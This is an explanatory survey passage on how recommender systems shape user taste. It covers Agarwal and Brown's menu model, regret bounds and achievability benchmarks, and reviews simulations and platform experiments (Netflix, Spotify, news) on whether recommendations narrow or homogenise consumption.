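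A recommender that knew the future rewards could match this benchmark by showing the right menus from the start. Knowing the rewards would not help it match another candidate benchmark, the best distribution achievable from an even memory vector, in which every item has the same share of past picks. For example, suppose the catalogue is large, each menu has two items and the minimum score is tiny. If v is comedy's share of past picks, comedy's score is about (1 + v)/2, documentary's is about (1 − v)/2, and every other item's is about 1/2. Only comedy gives a reward in the first half of the rounds (0.1 per pick), and only documentary does in the second half (1 per pick).

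When memory is even, v is close to zero and all scores are about equal, so a menu of comedy and documentary splits the picks in half. The benchmark assumes that split in every round, for a total reward of 0.05 × T/2 + 0.5 × T/2 = 0.275T. But the split does not last, because once half of the user's picks are comedies, documentary's score is down to 1/4, and it gets only a third of the picks even beside an item with a score of 1/2. The best a recommender can do is avoid comedy in the first half, earning nothing then and 0.25T in the second. Every recommender therefore falls at least T/40 short of the benchmark, even if it knows all the rewards in advance. In Agarwal and Brown's proof, an adversary sets the later reward after seeing the early picks, but with these numbers the rewards can be fixed in advance.

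### Distributions that can sustain themselves

*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) generalizes this obstacle. It proves that if every action near some state moves the system away by at least a fixed distance, then regret against that state grows linearly for some sequence of rewards. A state is therefore a reasonable benchmark only if the recommender can stay close to it.

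EIRD meets this requirement because the recommender can produce any of its members from any history. Agarwal and Brown use it as their benchmark and give algorithms with sublinear regret against it. But EIRD may exclude distributions that the recommender could sustain forever. In Ana's case, comedy can get at most (1 + v)/3 of tonight's picks. This is at least v when v is at most 1/2, so the service can bring comedy to half of her picks from any history, by putting it on every menu, and then hold it there. EIRD limits comedy to 1/3. If only comedy yields reward, a recommender with sublinear regret against EIRD could get a third less reward than the best long-run policy.

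A more ambitious benchmark would include every self-sustaining distribution, meaning every x that belongs to IRD(x). Agarwal and Brown prove that finding the reward of the best one to within about 1/n is NP-hard, even when rewards are fixed and the preference model is fully known. Their proof uses the problem of finding the largest independent set in a network, which is the largest set of nodes with no two directly connected.

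Each guest becomes an item, and only an additional item, item 1, gives a reward. The guests whose items each make up at least 1/n of the user's memory form a proposed group, which is valid if no two of them know each other. If the group is valid, item 1's score rises with the group's size. Otherwise, item 1 has the minimum score λ. The guests' items always have that minimum score. To get the most picks of item 1 in the long run, the recommender has to fill the rest of the user's memory with the largest valid group. With 90 guests, menus of two and λ = 1/3, a valid group of 30 can sustain item 1 at 62.5% of picks, and a valid group of 29 at 62.2%. A method that could reliably find the best percentage would therefore reveal the size of the largest valid group.

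The published proof sets λ at about k/n², which is inconsistent with its later formulas. Those formulas are correct for λ = 1/(k + 1), the value used here. The argument then works if the largest group has at most about a third of the guests, and adding guests who know everybody ensures this.

The result concerns the worst case, which real tastes may not resemble. But it rules out a fast method that works for every preference model, so using a benchmark much larger than EIRD probably requires further assumptions about taste.

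### How high entropy relates to achievability

The size of EIRD depends on the minimum score, λ. The worst history for an item leaves it with a score of λ and every other item with a score of 1. If the recommender still puts the item on every menu, it gets λ/(λ + k − 1) of the picks. The menu-time test shows that any distribution in which no item's share exceeds λ/(λ + k − 1) is achievable from every history, whatever the preference model.

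The even distribution gives each item 1/n, so it is certain to be in EIRD if λ is at least (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is consistent with the condition Brown and colleagues use. For 1,000 items and menus of 10, this threshold is 0.9%. The threshold was k²/n, or 10%, in the 2022 paper and k/n, or 1%, in its extension.

Setting λ = 0.01 is a mild requirement, but it guarantees little. No item is then guaranteed more than 0.11% of picks, compared with 0.1% under the even distribution. If a single item gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the benchmark's total reward may be only 1.1 per thousand rounds. Agarwal and Brown acknowledge that the best item may get only about T/n picks in such cases. The guaranteed share is 1.1% with λ = 0.1 and 5.3% with λ = 0.5.

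A distribution can have high entropy and still give one item too large a share to be in EIRD. Suppose one of the 1,000 items gets 10% of the picks and the others share the rest evenly. The entropy is 9.44 bits, close to the maximum of 9.97. But with λ = 0.1, the popular item's share is far above its guaranteed 1.1%, so for some preference models the distribution is not in EIRD. Moving 9% of all picks from that item to the others would bring the distribution into EIRD.

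Agarwal and Brown prove a general result of this kind. Take all distributions whose entropy is within g of the maximum, where g is in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Each of them lies within a distance proportional to τ of EIRD, where distance is the share of picks one would have to move, provided that

λ ≥ k² e^(g/τ)/n and τ ≥ e^(−g).

The proof splits a high-entropy distribution into nearly even distributions over large groups of items, plus a small remainder. An even distribution over a large enough group is in EIRD because no item has a large share. Mixtures of distributions in EIRD are also in EIRD, so the original distribution must be close to one in EIRD.

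Taken literally, these conditions require a very large catalogue. Together they make e^(g/τ) at least (1/τ)^(1/τ), and since λ cannot exceed 1, the catalogue needs at least k²(1/τ)^(1/τ) items. For menus of k = 10, that is 25,600 items at τ = 0.25 and a trillion at τ = 0.1.

The limit on the largest share leads to a more useful bound. Let m be the guaranteed share divided by the even share, that is, m = nλ/(λ + k − 1). Only a few items can exceed the guaranteed share, and concentrating a fraction q of all picks on so few items lowers the entropy by at least q(ln m − 1) nats. If the entropy is within g of the maximum and m is above e, one therefore has to move at most g/(ln m − 1) of the picks. For menus of 10 and an entropy 1 bit below the maximum:

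| Items | λ | Guaranteed share of any item | Picks to move, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.11% | 12% |

So in a very large catalogue, high-entropy distributions lie close to EIRD, even if the minimum score is low. But no individual user has such a distribution. With a million titles, an even choice among 500,000 of them has an entropy 1 bit below the maximum, and a person would have to make at least 500,000 picks to reach that entropy.

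If the items are genres instead, high entropy is realistic but the minimum score has to be much higher. With 20 genres and menus of four, λ must be at least 16% just to guarantee that the service can spread picks evenly across genres. To guarantee that it can give any one genre a tenth of the picks, λ must be at least a third. Someone who has watched nothing but comedy for years would then have to pick horror at least a tenth of the time when it appears beside three favourites.

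## Which algorithms work in the menu problem, and how strong are their guarantees?

Sublinear regret is hard to achieve against EIRD, the set of item distributions that a recommender can produce from any history. The recommender has to measure the user's scores, but every measurement adds picks to the user's memory, which may change the scores.

### Learning the whole rule first

The algorithm that Agarwal and Brown published in 2022 assumes uniform memory. It has five steps:

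1. Even out the memory. In each round, the recommender shows the k items that the user has picked least often, until all items have nearly equal shares of past picks.
2. Move to a nearby point. With four genres, this might be 26% comedy, 24% drama and 25% for each of the others. The recommender gets there by showing the items that are furthest behind their targets.
3. Query the scores at that point. One reference item appears on every menu, and every other item appears on exactly one. If the user picks comedy twice as often as the reference item from the menu they share, comedy's score is twice as high. The recommender then evens out the memory again and moves to the next point.
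4. Fit the model. Within an assumed family of rules, the recommender finds one that matches the measurements and uses it to predict the scores for every possible history.
5. Optimise. For the remaining rounds, the recommender chooses a target distribution, works out which mixture of menus would produce it, shows a menu from that mixture, and adjusts the target in response to the reward.

Learning takes a long time because the user's memory must barely change during a query. To measure scores with an error of about ε, the recommender needs about 1/ε² picks. If the memory already holds t picks, the new ones shift it by up to about 1/(ε²t). To keep this shift below ε, t must be at least 1/ε³. After the learning steps, errors of size ε add about εT to the regret. The total, about 1/ε³ + εT, is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/4), which gives regret of about T^(3/4). At that rate, halving the average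 regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds.

Finding the exact shape of EIRD would mean checking every possible history, so the recommender starts the last step with all the distributions that meet the entropy requirement rather than with EIRD itself. After each pick, it removes those that the fitted model rules out for the user's current memory. Apart from small errors in the model, this never removes a member of EIRD.

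Agarwal and Brown adjust the target using a modified version of FKM, an existing bandit method. In each round, the algorithm shifts the target slightly in a random direction before choosing a menu, then moves the target in that direction by an amount that depends on the size of the reward. A single reward gives very little information, but on average these adjustments lead towards distributions with higher rewards.

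### Why the queries stay close together

All the queries take place near the even distribution. The recommender therefore has to predict what a user would like after years of nothing but comedy from what the user likes after a balanced history. Agarwal and Brown call a family of preference models locally learnable if measurements in a small region are enough to predict the scores everywhere. Their examples include:

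- polynomials of limited degree in an item's own share of memory;
- certain polynomials in several items' shares, which can describe genres that reinforce one another and put the user off the rest;
- sums of a few waves, which can describe a user who goes through phases.

Piecewise preference rules are not locally learnable. For example, if a user's liking for comedy jumps once comedy passes half of all picks, a recommender can't detect the jump from measurements taken when picks are split almost evenly among several genres.

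Even for a straight line, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the prediction. With ten genres and menus of two, Agarwal and Brown prove that the recommender can reach any distribution in which every share is between 8.9% and 11.1%, provided the minimum score λ is at least 0.4. If it measures comedy's score at shares of 9% and 11% and extends the line to 100%, an error of 0.001 in each measurement can become an error of 0.09 in the prediction. To predict the score to within 0.01, it would have to measure to within about 0.0001, and estimating a probability near one half that precisely takes about 20 million picks. For higher-degree polynomials, the accuracy required in Agarwal and Brown's proof becomes exponentially stricter with the degree. The rate T^(3/4) doesn't reflect these accuracy requirements because it treats the number of items and the degree as constants.

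Measuring taste at distant points would avoid the need to extrapolate, but users with uniform memory never forget a pick, so moving between those points can take very many picks. Suppose a service wants to measure a user's taste at ten histories, each with half its picks from a different one of ten genres and the rest split equally among the other nine. The shortest such history has 18 picks, with 9 comedies and 1 of each other genre. For drama to have half the picks next, comedy's share has to fall to 1/18. The 9 comedies are still in memory, so the history must grow to 162 picks. Every further move multiplies its length by nine, and the tenth history needs about 7 billion picks.

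Agarwal and Brown prove more generally that if the points are far enough apart, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of points, even if the recommender can dictate every pick and read the scores exactly. They conclude that local learnability is essentially necessary for efficient learning. But their bound applies to methods that fit one model to queries at a fixed set of points, and their later algorithms do not do that.

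### Measuring again as memory moves

A recommender needs only tonight's scores to choose tonight's menu. The later algorithm by Agarwal and Brown therefore measures the scores with overlapping menus, uses them while the user's memory stays close to its state at that time, and measures them again once the memory has moved too far. It makes no assumption about the family of rules, and requires only that λ is at least k/n and that scores change smoothly, meaning that for some constant L, no score changes by more than L × d when the memory vector moves by a distance d.

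For discounted memory, let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the memory horizon, in picks. Measuring the scores to within ε takes about 1/ε² picks, and the results stay accurate for about εh picks, so measurement takes up about 1/(ε³h) of all rounds. Errors in the scores add about ε to regret per round. These two quantities are equal when ε = h^(−1/4), which gives regret of about T × h^(−1/4). Agarwal and Brown let the horizon grow with the length of the problem, as h = T^c for some c between 0 and 1, and regret is then about T^(1−c/4). Uniform memory corresponds to c = 1 and again gives T^(3/4).

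They also replace FKM with a method called Deferred Bandit Gradient. It estimates an item's reward from occasional picks by dividing each observed reward by the item's chance of being picked. If an item has a 0.1% chance of being picked and pays 1, the estimate is 1,000 when the user picks it and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average but varies widely. An estimate of 1,000 could shift the target distribution much too far, so the method spreads each estimate over many later rounds, such as 1 per round for 1,000 rounds. With sufficiently accurate scores, its regret is about n√T, so the slower rate of T^(3/4) comes mainly from the difficulty of measuring a user whose taste keeps changing.

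### When taste follows familiarity

EIRD excludes any distribution that the recommender would have to build up to. To include such distributions, Agarwal and Brown add two assumptions: memory fades, and an item's score stays within a certain factor of its familiarity. They call scores scale-bounded if, for every item i with share v_i of memory,

[(1 − λ)v_i + λ] ÷ σ ≤ f_i(v) ≤ σ × [(1 − λ)v_i + λ].

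The expression in brackets rises in a straight line from λ, for an item absent from memory, to 1, for an item that fills it. σ, which is at least 1, sets how far a score may differ from that line. With λ = 0.001 and σ = 1.5, a genre that makes up 30% of memory has a score between 0.20 and 0.45. A genre absent from memory has a score of at most 0.0015.

Such scores let the recommender keep a user's picks at almost any distribution. Suppose each menu shows two of ten genres, each genre's score equals its share of memory, and comedy's share is 90%. If comedy appears on 91% of menus, each time beside a randomly chosen other genre, the user picks it from 99% of those menus, so its share of picks stays at 90%. The recommender can raise or lower that share by showing comedy more or less often. But 90% comedy is not in EIRD, because a user who had never watched comedy would never pick it.

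The target set consists of every item distribution mixed with a small amount φ of the even distribution, where φ = 4kλσ². Agarwal and Brown call it the φ-smoothed simplex. With menus of two and the values of λ and σ above, φ is 1.8%, so the set includes distributions in which one item gets about 98% of picks. The set grows as λ falls, so a recommender can hold users at more extreme distributions when they are less willing to try unfamiliar items.

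The algorithm first evens out the user's memory and measures the scores. It then moves the whole memory vector step by step towards distributions that earn more, measuring again along the way. Each step takes about h rounds, because that is how long the user needs to forget. This leaves T/h steps, and a standard optimisation method loses about √(T/h) steps' worth of reward, or √(Th) rounds' worth. Since memory stays nearly still for only about h picks at a time, errors in measurement cost another T/√h. With h = T^c, the total is

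T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2).

This bound is smallest at c = 1/2, where it is again about T^(3/4). The guarantee disappears as c approaches 0, because taste changes too fast to measure. It also disappears as c approaches 1, because the recommender can no longer move the user's memory if rewards change late.

Agarwal and Brown defend the two assumptions as common in models of preference, citing Curmei and colleagues. But in several of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues collected, enjoyment faded over time, and scale-bounded scores allow little of this fading. The theorem requires σ to be at most √(n/(2k)), which is about 1.6 for ten genres and menus of two. In that case, once the expression in brackets has grown by a factor of 2.5, the genre's score cannot be lower than before.

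### Users with short memories

If the user's memory goes back only a fixed number of picks, it changes too fast for scores to be measured repeatedly. For scale-bounded scores, Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm that treats each item as an arm in an ordinary adversarial bandit, without measuring the scores. To play an arm, it keeps that item on the menu for a long block of rounds, always alongside the k − 1 items least familiar to the user.

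Suppose a service has 100 genres and menus of two, λ is 0.02, and scores lie exactly on the line (σ = 1). The user's memory starts out even and goes back about 100 picks. When the service begins a block for comedy, the user picks comedy half the time, and would keep doing so if taste were fixed. But each comedy pick makes comedy more familiar, so the chance of picking it rises to around 95% after about 100 rounds and to 98% in the long run.

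The regret is about T^(5/6), provided that the reward distribution changes at most about once every T^(2/3) × h rounds. Here φ is 3λk³σ⁶ and λ must be at least σ²k/n, so the target set is meaningful only if the catalogue size n exceeds 3k⁴σ⁸. With σ = 1, the catalogue needs more than 48 items for menus of two (k = 2) and more than 30,000 for menus of ten.

The proof's bounds are also very conservative. In the example, they guarantee only that comedy will get about 52% of picks. The proof also uses blocks so long that trying each of the 100 genres once would take about a trillion rounds, although the service could produce most of the change in a few hundred.

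Without scale-bounded scores, short memory can prevent learning even when the benchmark is EIRD and the rewards never change. If the discount factor γ is below 1/2, each pick weighs more than all earlier picks together, so the memory vector reveals the exact order of recent picks. Agarwal and Brown construct users whose taste depends arbitrarily on that order. Only item 1 gives a reward, and the best menu combines it with a particular group of unattractive items. A different, randomly chosen group is unattractive after each sequence of recent picks, so what the recommender learns after one sequence doesn't help it after another.

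Regret is then linear for up to about n^(log n) rounds, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. With 100 items and γ just below 1/2, this is roughly 100 billion rounds. The loss per round is small, however, because each menu in the construction holds half the catalogue, and even with the best menus the user picks item 1 only once in n rounds. With 100 items, the recommender loses at most 0.01 per round. The result rules out a general guarantee for users with very short memories, but it does not show that ordinary tastes are this hard to learn.

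### If the recommender knows how taste responds

Brown and colleagues treat the menu problem as one of control, the branch of mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system. The state of the system is the user's memory vector, and the recommender's action is a probability distribution over menus. They call the system locally controllable on a set of states if the recommender can move from any state in the set to any sufficiently close state with a single action. The distance the recommender can move the state in one round may shrink near the edge of the set.

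Because of this property, the recommender can run an ordinary optimisation method as though it could choose the memory vector directly, as long as it moves in small steps, and then find the menus that produce each step. The method optimises the user's memory, although reward depends on the user's picks. If memory moves slowly, memory and picks almost match. For example, to keep memory at 60% comedy, the recommender has to keep picks at about 60% comedy.

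The system is locally controllable on EIRD if λ is above (k − 1)/(n − 1), and on the φ-smoothed simplex if scores are scale-bounded. Regret then grows like √(T/θ) for EIRD and like √(T/(θλφ)) for the smoothed simplex, where θ is the smallest fraction of memory that new picks replace in a round (about 1/h for discounted memory). Ignoring other constants, a user with a memory of 500 picks would have to make 50,000 picks before the average loss against EIRD fell to 0.1. For the smoothed simplex with λ = 0.001 and φ = 1.8%, it would take about 2.8 billion picks, because the recommender can change memory only very slowly near the extremes.

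These rates require much more information. The recommender must know the scores for every history and, after each round, learn the reward every item would have given. The rates do not apply to uniform memory, because the fraction of the memory that each pick replaces shrinks towards zero.

The model also moves memory towards the expected distribution of picks, as if someone with a 60% chance of choosing comedy watched 60% of a comedy and 40% of a drama. A real user picks one or the other, so memory changes randomly. Brown and colleagues have a theorem for systems with disturbances, but a single real pick causes a larger disturbance than the theorem allows. Their general framework also has separate results for unknown dynamics, again √T if the recommender starts with an action that nearly holds the state still, and for bandit feedback, T^(3/4), but they don't apply either result to menus.

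### The results side by side

The rates below leave out logarithms and all factors other than T.

| Source | Memory | Other assumptions | Target set | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Brown, 2022 | Uniform | Locally learnable family; λ ≥ k²/n | High-entropy distributions in EIRD | T^(3/4) |
| Agarwal and Brown, later paper | Horizon of at least T^c, or uniform (c = 1) | Smooth scores; λ ≥ k/n | EIRD | T^(1−c/4) |
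| Agarwal and Brown, later paper | Horizon T^c, with c between 0 and 1 | Smooth, scale-bounded scores | Nearly every distribution | T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2) |
| Agarwal and Brown, later paper | Fixed horizon | Scale-bounded scores; λ ≥ σ²k/n; rewards change rarely | Nearly every distribution, if the catalogue is large enough | T^(5/6) |
| Agarwal and Brown, later paper | γ below 1/2 | Smooth scores; fixed rewards | EIRD | Linear for every algorithm, up to about n^(log n) rounds |
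| Brown and colleagues | Known, with a minimum speed of change | Known scores; full feedback; no randomness in memory | EIRD, or nearly every distribution if scores are scale-bounded | √T |

### What the guarantees mean for one person

Sublinear regret describes behavior over the very long run, which can exceed a user's lifetime here. One example has ten items, menus of two and a minimum score of 0.2, which is the lowest the later EIRD theorem allows and too low for the 2022 algorithm. For uniform memory, the regret bound includes the factor (n/λ)^(3/2), which is about 354. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so a bound of 354 × T^(3/4) gives no information until T is greater than 354⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. At 100 picks a day, one user would need about 430,000 years to make that many.

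This calculation leaves out logarithms, the smoothness constant L and the proof's numerical constants. One of those constants is a factor of 8, which alone multiplies the number of picks by 4,096. Even for the easiest users, with λ = 1 and every score equal and unchanging, this factor would leave the bound uninformative for the first million picks.

With fading memory, more rounds may not reduce the average loss. For a fixed horizon h, the EIRD bound on average loss per round is about 354 × h^(−1/4), however many rounds there are. It falls below 1 only if the user's memory goes back at least 1.6 × 10¹⁰ picks. The bound shrinks if the horizon grows with T, but it then describes a different user for each length of problem. The bound for scale-bounded scores has a factor of n⁴, or 10,000 for ten items, so with L = 1 it is uninformative until about 10¹⁶ picks even at the best horizon. The theorem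 also requires λ to be at least T^(−c/4) times a power of n. For λ = 0.001 and c = 1/2, that means at least 10²⁴ picks.

These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithms may do far better with an actual user. The comedy example, in which taste shifts within 100 picks, suggests that the bounds are very loose for some simple rules. But Agarwal and Brown report no simulations, so the theorems are better evidence about which tasks are possible in principle than about how a deployed system would perform.

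The algorithms also rely on knowing how the user's memory works. If someone watches 30 comedies and then 30 dramas, drama makes up 57% of memory with γ = 0.99 and 96% with γ = 0.9. A recommender with the wrong γ would miscalculate both the user's position and how fast it changes. For EIRD, Agarwal and Brown note that a lower bound on γ is enough, since the recommender can measure again whenever memory might have moved too far under any γ the bound allows. The bound does not help with choices missing from the log, such as comedies Ana watches on another service, which may also affect her taste.

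All of these results concern a single user, so the recommender has to learn each person's rule from scratch. A real service would pool data from many people. This could save a lot of time if their tastes responded in similar ways, but users may differ in how they respond as well as in what they like. Agarwal and Brown list the case of several users with related preferences as an open problem. Pooling would also change which users have to go through the learning period. In the 2022 algorithm, every user starts with a long period of choosing everything equally often, regardless of what they want to watch.

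### Does variety make learning easier?

In 2022, Agarwal and Brown argued from their results for diverse recommendations. A recommender that lets a user fixate on a few items may be unable to draw the user back to others when rewards change. If it keeps to sufficiently varied distributions of items, it can always redirect the user, and the learning problem becomes tractable. A platform interested only in reward would then have a reason to keep recommendations broad.

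That argument depends on uniform memory, under which a long run of comedies affects every later choice. If memory fades, the recommender can lead a user into a narrow taste and out again. In their later paper, Agarwal and Brown write that with scale-bounded scores it may be possible to persuade the user to pick the best item "in nearly every round".

The benchmark also favors concentration on one item. Its reward is a weighted sum of the items' shares, so, apart from ties, the best distribution in the smoothed simplex gives as much as possible to a single item. If one item yields a reward of 1 in every round and the others yield 0, the recommender's average reward equals that item's share of picks. Sublinear regret then requires the share to approach at least 1 − φ, which was 98% in the earlier example. If the user with 100 genres ends up choosing comedy 98% of the time, the entropy of their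 choices is 0.27 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for an even spread.

Exploration can narrow taste too. The algorithm for short memories learns an item's reward by getting the user absorbed in it, then repeats this with other items. At any given time, the user would be choosing almost entirely from one genre, even though their picks over the whole period might be spread across many genres and satisfy an entropy requirement like the one in the 2022 model.

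In these models, variety helps the recommender when it cannot undo its influence on the user. If it can undo that influence, and taste follows familiarity, the recommender can compete with far narrower distributions and still learn. Neither paper tests which case is closer to real people. A platform could still require variety by keeping the entropy requirement, or penalise concentration directly, since Brown and colleagues allow the loss to be any convex function of the distribution of picks that does not change too steeply. But if memory fades, the platform would need a reason to require variety other than the difficulty of learning.

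## Does recommendation narrow what people consume?

A platform would have a reason to require variety if its recommendations narrowed what people consume. Models in which recommendations shape taste predict narrowing, but only for users who respond as the models assume. Researchers have looked for the effect in simulations, which pair invented users with working algorithms, and on platforms, where they can compare groups of real customers. In many of the simulations, choices narrow or become more alike. Results from the platform experiments differ, largely because the experiments compare recommendations with different alternatives.

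### Simulated users who become more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, describes an early simulation of 100 users whose tastes never change. In every round, each user chooses one new item based on how much they expect to enjoy it and how high it is on the recommended list. One recommender ranks items by popularity, another by their attributes, a third by what the user's friends chose, and a fourth by matrix factorisation. A fifth ranks them at random, and an "ideal" one uses exact values for how much each user would enjoy each item.

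Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system rated most similar, and measured how alike the two were with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen. They compared this with its value under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained every round on choices they had influenced, all four ordinary ones made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing. Users who got less enjoyment than they would have under ideal recommendations had generally become more like their partners.

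This is homogenisation of choices, since no user's tastes changed. Chaney and colleagues also write that users consume a narrower range of items, but that can only be true of users as a group. Each simulated user consumes one new item per round, so everyone ends up with the same number of different items whatever the system recommends.

### More variety with recommendations, less variety over time

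The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues also measures the variety of what each person consumes, and its users can ignore the recommender. It starts from records of purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 Amazon customers from 2018 to 2020, and of plays of 9,254 artists by 366 users of the music site Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. The researchers fitted eight recommenders to the first six months of records and then simulated two years. Each simulated user makes as many choices a day as the real person did. For each choice, the user picks from a list of 20 recommendations with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The researchers ran the simulation with η set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and retrained the recommenders every month on the simulated choices.

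They measure one person's variety with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σ_i Σ_j |w_i − w_j| ÷ (2d²w̄),

where w_i is how often the person has consumed item i, d is the number of different items they have consumed, and w̄ is the average of the w_i. It is 0 if the person has consumed all those items equally often, and it approaches 1 as one item dominates. The same formula applied to everyone's choices together measures collective concentration, and the average Jaccard index over all pairs of users measures likeness.

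| Comparison | One person's choices | All choices pooled | Likeness between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher adoption rate, after two years | Amazon: little change or slightly more even; Last.fm: much more even | Amazon: more concentrated; Last.fm: little change | Amazon: higher, more than doubling with three recommenders; Last.fm: at most about 15% higher |
| Later months, at the same adoption rate | Less even on both | More concentrated on both, but levelling off | Amazon: higher; Last.fm: very slightly lower |

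Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is illusory because variety falls over time at every adoption rate. But those rates include zero, where nobody takes a recommendation, so recommendations cannot have caused the fall in that case. Measuring the effect of recommendations in this model requires comparing different adoption rates in the same month. On Last.fm, that comparison shows more even listening with recommendations, and the decline over time is similar at every rate.

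The decline may also come partly from the measure. Suppose a customer buys coffee with every second purchase and never buys anything else twice. The Gini coefficient is 0 after two purchases, 0.41 after 20 and 0.49 after 200, although the customer's habits have not changed. It rises because the favourite stands out more in a longer history. The coefficient also ignores items the person has never consumed, so someone who buys nothing but coffee scores 0, which means perfectly even consumption.

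The evidence for homogenisation is stronger, because in the Amazon data users' purchases become more alike as adoption rises, as well as over time. With SpectralCF, a recommender that uses broad patterns in the network of users and items, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while an electrical outlet sold 86% less.

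Much of this depends on what share of the catalogue a recommender covers. In the initial accuracy tests on the Amazon data, SpectralCF recommended only about 25 items, under 2% of the catalogue. The two other recommenders that concentrated sales most covered 4% and 7%, and the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. If people choose only from the same 25 items, their choices are bound to become more alike.

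### Responses that simulations assume

Even the independent choices in this simulation favour repetition. The items a user considers are 40% bestsellers, 40% the user's own most frequent choices and 20% unfamiliar items. Buying coffee therefore makes a user more likely to consider it next time, with or without a recommender.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, assume instead that users pick one item at random from a list of 30 and then rate it, with ratings that average 4 and rarely fall below 3.4. Across four datasets of films, music and products, they confirm earlier findings that some algorithms become less diverse over time and favour popular items more. But their simulated users almost never dislike a recommendation, so the system gets positive feedback on nearly every choice, whereas real users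 can correct a recommender by skipping what it offers.

Different assumptions can also reverse the result. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Zhang and co-authors in which users who relied more on recommendations consumed a less diverse set of items. Barlacchi and colleagues found the opposite for individual Last.fm listeners.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders include a large language model. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three such designs on data about films, books and local businesses. In the first, the language model invents interactions with items that nobody has chosen yet, to give the recommender more training data. In the second, it writes profiles of users and items. In the third, it makes the recommendations itself. The researchers simulated five periods and retrained each system after every period.

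The first two designs recommended items that were more popular than those people had really consumed, and this bias tended to grow from period to period. The third recommended items about as popular as people's real choices, or slightly less so. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because it made up 4% of its film recommendations and 13% of its business recommendations.

They also report a growing separation between two groups of users. On the film data, the distance between the groups' centres rose from 3.73 to 9.29 in the system that recommends directly, while a conventional recommender showed little or no such trend. These distances are measured in the system's internal description of its users. The two groups had watched almost the same mix of genres and received equally popular recommendations, so the growing distance is not evidence that their tastes had moved apart. The researchers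 also grouped users by their final positions and then traced them back in time, which makes a growing distance more likely.

The simulation's main runs count every recommendation as consumed, so users make no choices. The results therefore describe exposure and do not measure variety for any one person. For 86–92% of users, the language model gave most weight to an item that the system itself had added to their history. This share fell to 45–65% when half of the added items came from people's real behaviour. With this mix, the system became 24% better over the five periods at finding films that users actually went on to choose, whereas with recommendations alone it became up to 6% worse.

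The language models were GPT-4o and the much smaller OPT-6.7B, both far less capable than current models. Repeating the profile-writing step with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B produced similar kinds of bias and invention, but Park and colleagues did not report whether using a stronger model to make the recommendations would reduce these problems.

### Better recommendations at Netflix and in a news app

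The largest recent experiment found that improving a recommender increased the variety of what people watched. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared two groups among 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The group with the improvements played 1.2% more different titles than the other group, but its total plays, counting each episode separately, were only 0.6% higher.

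Concentration across all users, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of all titles' squared shares), fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The fall in plays is equivalent to going from 1,000 equally popular titles to 1,012. Plays changed only about a fifth as much as recommendations, so measuring only what was recommended would have overstated the effect on what people watched.

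Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles and came from the most popular 5%. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, probably because the system had too little data on those titles to find the right audience. Aridor and colleagues also found that people gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but rated a slightly smaller share of their plays positively.

All the authors worked at Netflix, and their baseline was an earlier version of a mature recommender. The experiment shows that two months of improvements broadened consumption slightly, but not whether Netflix's recommendations as a whole narrow it, because both groups received them.

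*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* instead uses random recommendations as its baseline. Its model of viewers' choices predicts that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%. They would show people a much wider range of titles but make what people watch hardly any more diverse.

In news, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) also reports broader consumption. Readers who received personalised recommendations explored a wider range of articles per day than a control group and clicked on less popular ones. By one measure, the popularity of what they read each day fell by about 4–5%. Lower popularity is weak evidence of a wider range of subjects, since someone can read ten little-known articles about the same football club.

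### One podcast experiment with opposite results

Personalisation appeared to narrow what people listened to on Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen showed them a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, an algorithm chose the podcasts based on each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

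Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one, the entropy of their podcast categories was 11.5% lower than in the group without personalisation. Across all users, however, average entropy was 21% higher. The two results are consistent because someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, and personalisation increased the number of people who streamed anything by 36%. Multiplying 1.36 by 0.885 gives 1.20, which accounts for nearly all of the 21% rise.

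Neither figure alone shows whether personalisation narrowed anyone's choices. The first compares different sets of people, because personalisation attracted listeners who would otherwise have streamed nothing. If these newcomers tried only one or two podcasts, the average among listeners would fall even if nobody's range had narrowed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group. Their entropy fell by 0.07, compared with a value of 0.69 for an even split between two categories. This is the experiment's best evidence of narrowing, although the researchers had to estimate who those people were from their age, gender and account age.

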